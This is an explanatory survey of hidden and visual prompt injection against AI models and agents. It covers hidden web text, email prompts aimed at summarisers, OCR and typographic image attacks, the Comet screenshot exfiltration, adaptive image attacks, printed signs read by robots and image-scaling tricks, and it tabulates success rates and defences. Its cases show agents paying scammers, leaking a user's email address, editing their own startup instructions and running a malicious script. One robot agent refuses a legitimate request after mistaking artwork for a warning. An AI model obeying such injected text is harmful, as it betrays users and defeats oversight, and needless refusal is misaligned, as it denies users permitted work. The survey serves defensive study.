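| Alternative text of an image | Not normally | No |
| Element one pixel in size | No | Yes |
| Note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

The extractor dropped the comment and the alternative text and output the other four as ordinary page text. A person saw a price of £52, while the model received the same price followed, a few lines later, by a request to say the service was free.

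Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like the system's scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time the assistant gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents and found none.

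The extraction result is firmer than the refusals. An extractor follows fixed rules, and Saxton had already found that hidden text got through every extractor tried, whereas a model's response can change with the wording or from one run to the next. Even if the three runs counted as independent trials, three refusals would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a model that follows the instructions more than half the time. The instructions were also easy to recognise, because a request for configuration files is out of place on a page about bins. The test shows that an assistant can receive hidden instructions and refuse them, but not how often assistants do so.

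Saxton does not rely on the refusals either. In Saxton's home system, only one part may read web pages, and its tools are read-only. If any part reads a page, a small program outside the model blocks that part from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of the run. The program did not have to block anything during the test, but Saxton checks it separately by replaying recorded tool calls. It would stop an assistant from emailing the files, but not from telling the user that the subscription was free, because giving a false answer requires no tool.

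An instruction to AI readers is not always an attack. While assessing sources for a search system that autumn, Saxton found two with text addressed to AI readers. One was a company's technical documentation, which included an instruction for any AI reading it to fetch an index file first.

### OpenRAG-Soc: the same problem on 6,200 pages

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measures how often models follow such instructions and how much simple defences help. Its benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, imitates a retrieval-augmented system that answers questions using social media posts, blogs and similar pages. The attacker controls some of the pages but cannot see the system's prompts or the model's internals.

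The benchmark has 6,200 pages, and each page with an injected instruction has a harmless counterpart. Guo and Wei placed the instructions in five ways: hidden passages within the text (1,330 pages), text positioned off screen (1,280), alternative text (1,280), labels for screen readers (980) and zero-width characters, which are invisible (1,330). About half the pages have a visible version of the instruction and half a hidden one. The collection also includes harmless pages that contain commands, as a recipe or repair guide does, and about 200 PDF and vector-image files.

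The system cuts the extracted text into overlapping passages and gives the model the five most relevant to the question by default. Guo and Wei tried one search method that matches words and several that match meaning. They tested Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and two sizes of Llama 3, which were all well behind the leading models by 2026.

They tested three defences. Sanitisation removes hidden elements and risky attributes from the HTML but keeps the visible text. Normalisation deals with invisible and lookalike characters. Attribution gating requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer, and the system regenerates any sentence without a citation. The attack success rate was the percentage of questions for which the model followed an injected instruction.

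| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitisation | Normalisation | All three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Alternative text | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

Sanitisation cut the success of hidden passages by almost two thirds but had no real effect on zero-width characters, while normalisation did the reverse. An application that uses only one of them therefore remains exposed to one of the two attacks. Neither had much effect on attacks through screen-reader labels, so most of the improvement against those probably came from attribution gating.

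Some attacks succeeded even after sanitisation, partly because the sanitiser keeps visible text and half the pages had visible instructions. Of the attacks that got past the defences, 49% used visible commands in the body of the page. Another 31% used invisible or lookalike characters inside code samples, which normalisation can miss. In the remaining 20%, the user's question resembled the injected task. The same difficulty arose in Howard's quiz, where a request to solve every problem also covered the hidden one.

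The 24.9% for the undefended system is harder to interpret, because the paper is unclear about which prompt that system used. According to one passage, every configuration used the same prompt, which forbade the model to follow instructions in retrieved text. Another passage describes the undefended system as using standard prompting. If the first description is correct, the models followed about a quarter of the injected instructions even though the prompt forbade it.

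Guo and Wei used an automatic detector to determine whether the model had obeyed, and compared its results with human judgements of 1,200 answers. When the detector reported obedience, it was right 92% of the time, and it found 89% of the cases that people had identified. Their detailed counts add up to 1,400 answers, not 1,200, so the reporting contains an error. Scoring part of the final results by hand was more reassuring, as it changed the average attack success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points and left the order of the defences unchanged.

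The defences reduced the system's usefulness only slightly. Sanitisation and normalisation together lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. They also slightly lowered the quality of search results on clean pages, from 0.462 to 0.450 on a scale where 1 means that a relevant result always comes top. Sanitisation added 31 milliseconds and normalisation five to a median answer time of about one second. Guo and Wei call the drawbacks of all three defences negligible but do not give a separate figure for the loss of answers.

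They then repeated the attacks on 2,350 pages from real blogs, product documentation and forums. The attacks succeeded 22.7% of the time without defences and 4.3% with all three. When they adapted the wording of the instructions, the rates rose to 28.9% and 5.4%. This was a fairly mild adaptive test, since the attacker still did not know the system's prompts. Pandya and colleagues ran stronger attacks against other defences, and those were much more damaging.

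OpenRAG-Soc measures whether a model obeys hidden instructions and how far an attacker can push chosen pages up the search results. Sanitisation and normalisation together reduced the second effect. Neither measure covers false information. If the hidden text on Saxton's page had given a different price, and a model had repeated it, that would not have counted as a successful attack. Attribution gating might not help in that case, because the model could cite the hidden sentence as its source. Guo and Wei also leave out pages that use scripts to change their content after loading, which they name as a gap for later work.

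### Websites that seek payments from agents

Most reports of hidden instructions in real use come from companies that sell protection against them. Their products let them see attacks that outsiders don't, but they profit when a threat looks serious. They also tend to see that an attack was attempted but not whether it worked.

In July 2026 the cloud security company Zscaler reported two campaigns on live websites. The first, according to Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, used fake documentation for a software library. The attackers filled the page with search terms so that coding agents would find it. Off-screen text and metadata for search engines presented a $3 licence as the fix for an error. Human visitors could see payment options too, so the site was also a scam aimed at programmers.

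Zscaler tested the site with an agent that had a web browser and a payment tool, running it with 26 models in an isolated environment where no real money was at risk. The agent paid when it ran on four of the models: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It had no spending limit, which made payment easier than it would be in a careful deployment. Zscaler does not give the number of attempts per model or report a comparison with the hidden text removed. Because the page also contained a visible request for payment, the test cannot establish how much the hidden text contributed to the payments.

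The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions to treat it as the official address. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they could compare it with the genuine site. When the genuine site was unavailable, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake if other sources were present, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it if it was the only source. An agent that checks a known address first would therefore have avoided the mistake in these tests.

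Zscaler describes the results as "measurable real-world impact", although they come from its own isolated tests. The cryptocurrency wallet on the payment site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests the attacker may have used it in earlier scams. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts, but this possible motive is not evidence that any agent paid.

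Secondary accounts can lose the distinction between payments made in tests and actual losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Zscaler's report identifies no victim and no payment by an agent outside its tests.

### Emails written for a person and an assistant

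Email is a more direct route for an attacker than a website, because the attacker can send the text to a chosen person whose assistant may read it automatically. Barracuda, which sells email security, described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails in its *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025).

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more detailed case, which Barracuda published on 7 October 2026. The email resembled internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on the sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment, aimed at the human reader, that led to malware or the theft of login details. It also contained hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant's summary describe the email as legitimate or urgent, so someone who had overlooked it might go back and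 open it.

In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden text meant to make the assistant's summary list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority action. This could work even if the assistant had no access to a bank account, because an employee who trusted the summary could make the payment. Barracuda did not reveal how widespread the phishing campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no confirmed victims.

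According to ThreatCluster's *AI Email Summarizers Vulnerable to Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks*, hidden text changed the summary in every controlled test run by another security company, Forcepoint, producing inflated invoice amounts and wrong dates. Saxton's assistant refused to follow similar hidden text, but neither result gives a general success rate because the products and instructions were different.

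The clearest case of invoice fraud aimed at agents came later that month. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarises a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The messages impersonated a cybersecurity company and contained invoices for about $88,000. They appeared to come from executives at the recipient's own company, usually went to financial controllers, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. Fabricated earlier replies made the request look like part of an existing conversation.

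Attackers used both styling and invisible Unicode characters to hide an instruction for any email agent to forward the message and its invoice to an address that looked like the company's accounts-payable contact. Forwarding is a routine task, and it might have put the invoice into a queue where staff or software expected genuine bills. Either sanitisation or normalisation could in principle have removed the instruction before a model read the email.

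Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others recognised the attack and recommended reporting the email. These results concern what the models reported, and Trent does not describe an agent that forwarded the message or a company that paid. Sublime also sells a detection service, which Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* advertises on the same page that lists its report of the campaign.

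### Hidden text aimed at filters

In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) write that almost all the prompt injections Sublime had observed in real use were attempts to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. These attacks target the models that filter email rather than office assistants.

Some of these emails hide harmless text instead of an instruction. In one phishing message, the attacker had hidden text copied from a genuine newsletter, hoping it would influence the classifier. Sublime Security says that enough hidden text might change the decision if the other signs of fraud are weak, but its own system caught the message. A researcher who told IT Brew about a few dozen similar cases in one week had not seen the method succeed.

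Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda has counted more than a million phishing attacks that use hidden text, a practice it calls text salting. The figure shows that hidden text is common in phishing, but it doesn't measure how many of the messages contained instructions to AI assistants or got past a filter.

Microsoft's much larger numbers should be read with the same caution. Kochavi and Wolstencroft searched email for invisible characters that might hide instructions to an AI. Their search found about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily total reached about 2.37 million later that month, and the volume stayed high until mid-May. About 96% of the messages came from senders with finance-related names.

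Kochavi and Wolstencroft examined a sample and found single invisible characters that the senders had placed inside words such as "funding", but no instructions to an AI. A person still saw the normal word, but a filter looking for that exact sequence of letters might miss it. A classifier could also split the altered word into unfamiliar tokens and fail to recognise it.

Here the attackers wanted people to read the word and software to miss it, the opposite of a hidden instruction. Normalisation helps in both cases if it runs before the filter. Kochavi and Wolstencroft report that other checks, such as the reputation of the sender and links, flagged over 99% of the emails. Microsoft's filters can also take a picture of the message and run OCR on it, which recovers the words as the recipient sees them.

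## Text inside images

Scanned invoices, screenshots and photographs of signs contain words, but the image file usually stores them only as pixels. A system can recover the words by running OCR and passing the text to the main model, or by giving the picture to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text and can read the words without separate OCR. A text filter can check the OCR output before the main model receives it, but a system that relies on a vision-language model may have no extracted text to check.

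### OCR and direct reading

An OCR program finds the parts of a page that contain text, divides them into lines and turns each line into characters. For a picture *x* and a user's request *q*, the main model receives *q* and the recognised text *t* = OCR(*x*). A filter can first check *t*, which is all the model will receive from the picture. But *t*, like text extracted from a PDF, does not record the size or colour of the words.

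A vision-language model receives *q* and the picture *x* itself. It converts the picture into lists of numbers, so a filter has no written version of the words to check. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that words in a picture can therefore bypass safeguards that cover only text. A filter can still check the model's answer, but that answer may already be a tool call.

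Direct reading has practical advantages over OCR, which adds computation, passes errors on to later steps and adapts poorly to new languages and layouts, according to *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025). A developer can also use both methods, running OCR for the filter while the model reads the picture. The filter and the model then process the same file separately, as a virus scanner and an application do, and may interpret it differently.

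| Method | What the model receives from the picture | What a text filter can check |
|---|---|---|
| OCR | The recognised words | The same words, without their appearance |
| Direct reading | The picture | None of the words in the picture |
| Direct reading, with OCR for the filter | The picture | A separate reading, which may differ from the model's |

A person and a model can also read different words in the same picture. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues made 300 images, each with a short text in thin outlines on top of another formed by soft shading. Ten people read both texts correctly in 96% of the images. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read 80% to 100% of the outlined texts correctly but at most 1% of the shaded ones, even when the prompt explained where to look.

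When the researchers reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and neither people nor models could read the outlined text, but the models read at least 94% of the shaded texts. The size of the image that reaches the model can therefore determine which message it reads. All the images used one style of lettering, so the experiment does not show how common such disagreements are in ordinary documents.

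### Making OCR read the opposite word

Attacks on OCR are older than vision-language models. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) made small changes to pictures of printed words so that a person still read the original word but the open-source program Tesseract returned its opposite. They tested 120 pairs of similarly spelled opposites, such as "hire" and "fire", in 16 common typefaces and styles. The attack succeeded for more than 90% of the words in most typefaces and styles, and the lowest rate was 79%.

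They then altered whole pages of publicly released emails. In one, Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday 21 May instead of Tuesday 19 May, and the length of a visit as 50 minutes instead of five. In another, an announcement that the United States would increase its forces in Afghanistan came out as saying it would decrease them. Both converted texts were fluent English and contained no instructions for a filter to find.

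Software that processed the text made further errors. Song and Shmatikov selected 250 film reviews that a program had correctly classified as positive or negative, then altered images of those reviews. The program classified only 5% of the reviews correctly from the OCR output. On a second set of reviews, its accuracy fell from 100% to zero, although the attack needed to change only 1% to 2% of the words in each review.

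The attacker in these experiments had complete access to Tesseract's recognition model. Song and Shmatikov list transfer to other OCR programs as a limitation. Changes strong enough to survive printing and scanning usually made Tesseract reject the picture as too noisy, though Song and Shmatikov got one altered word to work on paper. The experiments used a 2018 version of Tesseract, so the success rates are weak evidence about current OCR.

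### Invoices read without OCR

Removing the OCR step does not prevent these attacks. Pintore and colleagues tested Pix2Struct and Donut, two small models that answer questions about a document directly from its image. They used 1,000 images from a collection of real invoice-related documents, with five questions about each. The attacker could make faint changes across the whole page or confine them to a small area, such as a logo or stamp.

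The researchers studied attacks meant to produce a particular false answer to one question, false answers to several questions, or any wrong answer. They manipulated both models. In their example, a small patch in the corner of an invoice changes the model's answer, which could lead an automated payment system to authorise an unwanted payment. A clerk checking the invoice would still see the correct details and would have no converted text to compare them with.

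The attacker needed full knowledge of the model, the way it processed images and the question it would receive. Pintore and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound. A fixed question is realistic in automatic invoice processing, where a program may ask for the same details every time. But altering a document to spoil the answers to some questions did not generally spoil the answers to others. Pix2Struct was also unreliable before any attack, scoring only 51% on these documents by a measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct answers.

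### From a labelled apple to 1,162 photographs

A typographic attack uses written words in an image to change what a model says or does in response. Unlike the altered dots in the previous examples, the words are usually readable. An attacker may use them to make a model misidentify an object. A user may put a forbidden request in a picture, hoping the model will answer it. A third party may place instructions where another person's agent will read them. A model's resistance to one of these attacks is weak evidence that it will resist the others.

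*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described the attack on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod, The Decoder reported. OpenAI traced a similar error to a unit inside the model that responded both to pictures of piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could therefore make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

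CLIP classifies an image by turning it and each possible label into lists of numbers, then choosing the label whose list is most similar to the image's. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which for lists *u* and *v* is *u · v* / (|*u*| |*v*|). Because CLIP learned to recognise written words as well as objects, a word written in the image can move the image's list towards the list for that word and so change the label CLIP chooses.

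*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer models still had this weakness. Nine people photographed 660 kinds of object next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, producing 1,162 images. For each photograph, the researchers made one version with the writing covered and another with the same word added digitally. Comparison with the covered version separates the effect of the word from any difficulty in recognising the object.

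The models had to choose between the object and the word on the note. Across 99 models that work like CLIP, the handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. One model design scored between 68% and 92% on the labelled photographs, depending on which collection of images it was trained on.

Models that write answers also made errors, but the best made few:

| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
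|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All the LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested use the same image-reading component, from OpenAI's CLIP. On its own, this component scored 34% on the labelled photographs, worse than guessing between two options. The largest LLaVA model scored much higher, which suggests that a larger language model can partly correct for a vulnerable image-reading component. Digitally added words had similar effects to handwritten ones, which supports the common practice of testing with artificial images.

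The word on the note was one of only two answers the model could choose, which may have encouraged some of the errors. The test also did not include images with written instructions. GPT-4o's small loss of accuracy shows that it could usually tell an object from its label, but a model could do that and still follow instructions in an image.

### Users who put requests in pictures

A user may put a forbidden request in a picture, hoping that the model has learned to refuse it only as typed text. A filter that checks the typed message may find only a harmless reference to the picture. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence against typographic attacks, cites FigStep as an example of this method and treats it separately from misleading labels.

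*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) cites MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark in which such pictures raised the attack success rate on models with safety training from 5% to 77%. But pictures do not necessarily work better than typed text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) compares 1,000 harmful prompts in both forms and subtracts the success rate for text from the rate for images, so a negative result means that typing the request works better.

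OCR can help here by giving the filter the words in the picture, as it did for image spam. The user is the attacker in these tests, so they do not show whether a model would obey a stranger's instructions while working on a user's request.

### The Comet screenshot

In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that an AI assistant could follow a stranger's instructions hidden in a screenshot. Perplexity's browser Comet let users screenshot a web page and ask its assistant about it. The researchers described a page with instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background, which a person would be unlikely to notice. When the user took a screenshot and asked a question, the assistant followed the instructions, which in the demonstration told it to find the user's email address and send it to another website.

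Chaikin and Sahib write that text recognition, possibly OCR, extracted the words and that Comet passed them to the model without separating them from the user's question. They could not be sure it was OCR because Comet's code is not public. If it was, Perplexity could have filtered the extracted words or marked them as untrusted, but if the model read the screenshot directly, there were no extracted words to filter.

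Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Simon Willison, in a post of the same title, noted that Brave had not made clear whether Perplexity had fixed it. The demonstration shows that the attack worked in a released product, but Brave gave no success rate and reported no victims. Brave makes a competing browser and was planning its own AI features.

### Why earlier attacks failed on stronger models

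A third party's image has to compete with the user's request, which is not a problem for a user who hides a forbidden request in a picture. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well images could redirect three leading commercial models and three open ones. Each test combined a document image with an ordinary question about the document, and the attacker could change only the image.

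In 100 tests, the attacker tried to make the model call a tool that the developer's instructions allowed only if the user's request explicitly required it. The call had to use the model's correct format and contain exactly the details the attacker had chosen. In another 100 tests, the developer's instructions contained invented personal information that the model was told not to reveal, and the attacker tried to obtain a particular piece of it.

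Earlier attacks mostly failed. Two methods that changed an image's pixels with the help of other models never succeeded on any of the six models. A third worked most often on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it induced tool calls in 10% of tests. Plain written instructions succeeded in 18% of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% on GPT-5.5, but never on Claude Opus 4.7.

Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have had less training in following instructions from images than from text, and so may treat words in a picture as part of the document. Exact tool calls are also hard to induce, because a language model with a vocabulary of *N* tokens has *N*ᴸ possible outputs of length *L*, whereas a classifier with *K* labels has only *K*. A single mistake in the tool's name or details can make the call fail. An image prepared on one model may therefore confuse another without making it produce the required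 call.

### Results of the adaptive attack

The new attack also placed readable text in the image, but it adapted the wording to each model. This made it much more successful:

| Model | Tool calls, best earlier attack | Tool calls, adaptive attack | Personal information, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |

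The 47% is the share of tests in which the attacker eventually found an image that worked, not the chance that a first attempt would succeed. Without adaptation, the attack induced tool calls in 6% of tests on GPT-5.5, 4% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The full attack could require up to 1,600 model queries per test, which is expensive and might attract attention if the attacker had to use the victim's own service.

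An attacker can avoid some of these queries by preparing the image on a different model. Images prepared for Claude Opus 4.7 triggered tool calls in 20% of tests on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers moved the text to a different document with a different user request, it worked in 30% of tests on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When the text was almost the same shade as its background, the attack's success rate fell to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but was still 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the first two models, then, the attack needed text that an attentive user looking at the image could have seen.

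Chen and colleagues also tested a simulated version of OpenClaw, an AI agent, connected to a public chat channel. OpenClaw instructed the model not to obey outside content. Text messages alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messages combined with an image succeeded in 90% of tests on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack made the agent change a file that it loads as part of its instructions whenever it starts, so the effect could outlast the conversation. In a single demonstration, the researchers used the attack to make a real OpenClaw agent download and run a malicious script.

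In the main tests, Chen and colleagues supplied each image as part of the user's message, which may have made the attack easier. Agents can also receive images as tool output, which models learn to give less authority, and the researchers expect the attack to work less well in that case.

By December 2026, OpenAI's leading public model was GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and Google had released Gemini 4. The published success rates do not apply to these newer models.

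### Seven defences against the same images

Chen and colleagues then tested seven defences against the images from their tool-call experiment. Two added instructions to the prompt, and two reduced the image quality to make the attacker's text harder to read. The other three used GPT-5 mini to extract the text and gave it to the main model along with the original image.

The table gives the attack success rate for each defence:

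| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat words in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to use only tools the user asks for | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Strong image compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrinking the image and enlarging it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR text with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
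| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered OCR text between untrusted-data markers | 21% | 6% | 5% |

OCR with untrusted-data markers gave the most consistent protection, but it still left GPT-5.5 vulnerable in about a fifth of the tests. The other defences varied greatly in effectiveness between models. Shrinking and enlarging the image almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An instruction about tools helped Gemini but did almost nothing for GPT-5.5. A developer who changes models would therefore need to test the defences again. With 100 tests per model, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

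Filtering the OCR text was less effective than it might seem, probably because the main model still received the image. The filter could remove an instruction from the extracted text, but the model could still read it in the image. Giving the model only the filtered text would prevent this, but it would also remove diagrams and much of the layout. Chen and colleagues did not test this option.

They also did not adapt the attack to any of the defences, which they added only after preparing the images for undefended models. An attacker who knew about the markers or the image processing might do better, so the 21%, 6% and 5% are best read as results against an attacker unaware of the defences.

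### When the words in a screenshot look harmless

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing test for agents that use websites. Some of these agents receive only screenshots of a page, while others also receive a list of its buttons and links. The researchers added pop-ups to copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up resembled an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in, but its button led to a malicious page or download. The button's destination appeared in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

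Even perfect OCR would extract only an ordinary notice here. The attack counted as successful if the agent requested the file, typed into the false sign-in page or granted the permission. Against agents without defences, it succeeded in 92% of runs when they received only screenshots and 89% when they also received the list. Most of the defences made little difference even before the attacker adapted to them, although several had almost completely stopped older pop-ups that stated the malicious task openly.

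SnapGuard, a detector that combines visual features of a screenshot with phrases extracted by OCR, did much better at first. It cut the attack's success rate to 24% on the screenshot agents and 16% on the others. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the image's complexity rather than from the extracted phrases. Once the attacker adapted the pop-ups to SnapGuard, the success rates rose to 78% and 81%. Across all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent, roughly the same as with no defence.

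Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector on their own attack pages. It stopped all the fixed attacks but flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for screenshot agents and 77% for the other agents, compared with 1% before retraining. The main experiments used an open model with 8 billion parameters, so the success rates may not apply to leading commercial agents, though the attacks also worked on two other open models.

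*MIRAGE* (2026) suggests that the problem is not limited to web pages. It tested five phone agents with injected content in screenshots from ten apps, and every agent was vulnerable. More realistic content was not more likely to succeed, so a filter that looks for odd-looking screens would not be enough. The benchmark examined only the agent's next action on a single screenshot, not a whole task.

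*AgentHijack* (2026) used altered patches of an image instead of readable words, and followed the attacks further, from the model's output to their effects on the computer. The patches often affected the output, but many of the resulting commands failed when the agent's software tried to interpret or run them. Some still changed things on the test computers. The attacker had to prepare each patch for a specific model and software, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that pixel changes prepared on other models did not work on the ones they tested.

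### Printed signs and robots

The same problem arises with robots in physical spaces, where anyone who can put up a sign can supply text. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied a system in which a language model plans the actions of robots in a simulated kitchen. In their scenario, an attacker leaves a printed notice that tells a robot to break a mug and an egg. The system had no text recognition, so the researchers simulated it by adding the notice's words directly to the robot's list of observations.

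When one robot was putting food in a fridge, the notices achieved between 20% and 70% of the attacker's aims, depending on their wording. A more complicated goal required four actions in the right order, and average success for the three kinds of wording tested on both goals fell from 63% to 15%.

With two robots, a notice read by the first also affected the second, which carried out harmful actions in all five runs even though its own observations contained no attack. A notice read by the second robot never affected the first. The system asked the model to plan for both robots at once and always listed the first robot's observations first, so the first robot's notice could influence the second robot's plan. Sending a separate request for each robot reduced the problem but did not remove it.

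Nagaraja and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound, because real text recognition would sometimes misread a notice or miss it. They used GPT-4o mini, a small older model, and ran each attack only five times. The experiment shows what a planner may do once it has the words on a sign, but it did not measure how often text recognition would read them correctly from a camera image.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested that step with real printed notes. They photographed a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, and gave the pictures to three vision-language models. The notes redirected GPT-4o in 27.0% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The models only produced plans from the photographs, and the arm did not carry them out.

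Attacks succeeded more often when the command included the full sorting rule (32% of trials on GPT-4o and 41% on Gemini) than when it named only the correct basket (19% and 21%). In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation, so a monitor that read these explanations could have caught most of the attacks in this experiment.

*CHAI* (2025) reports higher success rates, up to 93%, for signs designed to mislead systems that land drones, drive cars or track objects. It also tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle. These rates are not directly comparable with Samarakoon and colleagues' results, because *CHAI* searched for effective signs, while the notes on the sorting table were fixed in advance.

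Covering all the text in the photographs stopped every attack on the sorting task. A warning in the prompt was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and a second check of the plan was 85% to 100% effective. But Samarakoon and colleagues note that these defences could interfere with tasks that require a robot to read labels.

Some signs contain information that a robot should take into account before acting. In one demonstration from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user asked a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. An agent using GPT-4o ignored the warning and planned to move the toy. In another scene, the same agent refused a legitimate request because it mistook the words in a nearby artwork for a safety warning. The paper's own system, which judged whether the text was relevant to the task,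 handled both scenes correctly.

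## Images resized before the model sees them

Many AI systems shrink large images before the main model receives them, because smaller images need less computation and some models accept only one size. İncidelen and colleagues used pictures with two texts to show that the size of an image can determine which words a model reads. An attacker can make a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows an instruction, or a different object, once the system has shrunk it. A filter that runs OCR on the uploaded file may find nothing, because the words become readable only in the smaller copy.

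### What shrinking discards

Suppose a system reduces a photograph from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each four-by-four block. The copy therefore keeps one million of the original 16 million pixels (6.25%), and the other 15 million have no effect on it.

Shrinking an image by keeping only some of its pixels usually works because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, but it can fail on fine, regular patterns. For example, a picture might show a white fence with boards three pixels wide and dark gaps one pixel wide. If the resizer keeps every fourth pixel, starting on a gap, the small copy shows a dark wall. This effect, called aliasing, happens by accident in ordinary pictures. In an image-scaling attack, someone causes it deliberately and chooses what the small copy will show.

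Averaging reduces the problem. Area scaling weights every pixel in the block equally, so the fence would come out light grey, much as it looks from a distance. Bilinear and bicubic scaling, two other common methods, average only the pixels around each sampling point and weight the nearest ones most.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out how much of the original each method uses. If each side of the image shrinks by a factor *β*, and each average spans *σ* pixels in both directions, the share *r* of pixels that affect the copy is limited by

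*r* ≤ *σ*² / *β*²

up to a maximum of 100%. For the software versions they examined, the formula gives these limits:

| Method | Span in pixels | Sides four times smaller | Sides eight times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear in OpenCV and TensorFlow | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic in OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Bilinear and bicubic in Pillow | Grows with the reduction | 100% | 100% |
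| Area scaling | Grows with the reduction | 100% | 100% |

The table shows that a method with the same name can work differently in OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow, which are all widely used software libraries. The share of pixels used also falls as the original gets larger, and whoever supplies the image chooses its size. Even a share of 100% does not guarantee safety, because a few heavily weighted pixels can still dominate the result.

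### A sheep that became a wolf

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the attack against image-recognition systems in *Seeing is Not Believing*. All nine popular models they examined accepted only images of a fixed size, in most cases 224 to 299 pixels a side. Even systems with their own cameras often had to resize images. NVIDIA's sample models for self-driving cars took images of 200 by 66 pixels, and none of the cameras NVIDIA recommended produced that size.

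In one attack that exploited image resizing, Baidu's online recognition service labelled a picture "Grey Wolf" with a confidence score of 0.94, although a person saw a sheep. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun and Tencent. These companies did not disclose how they resized images, but this gave little protection because only a few methods were in common use.

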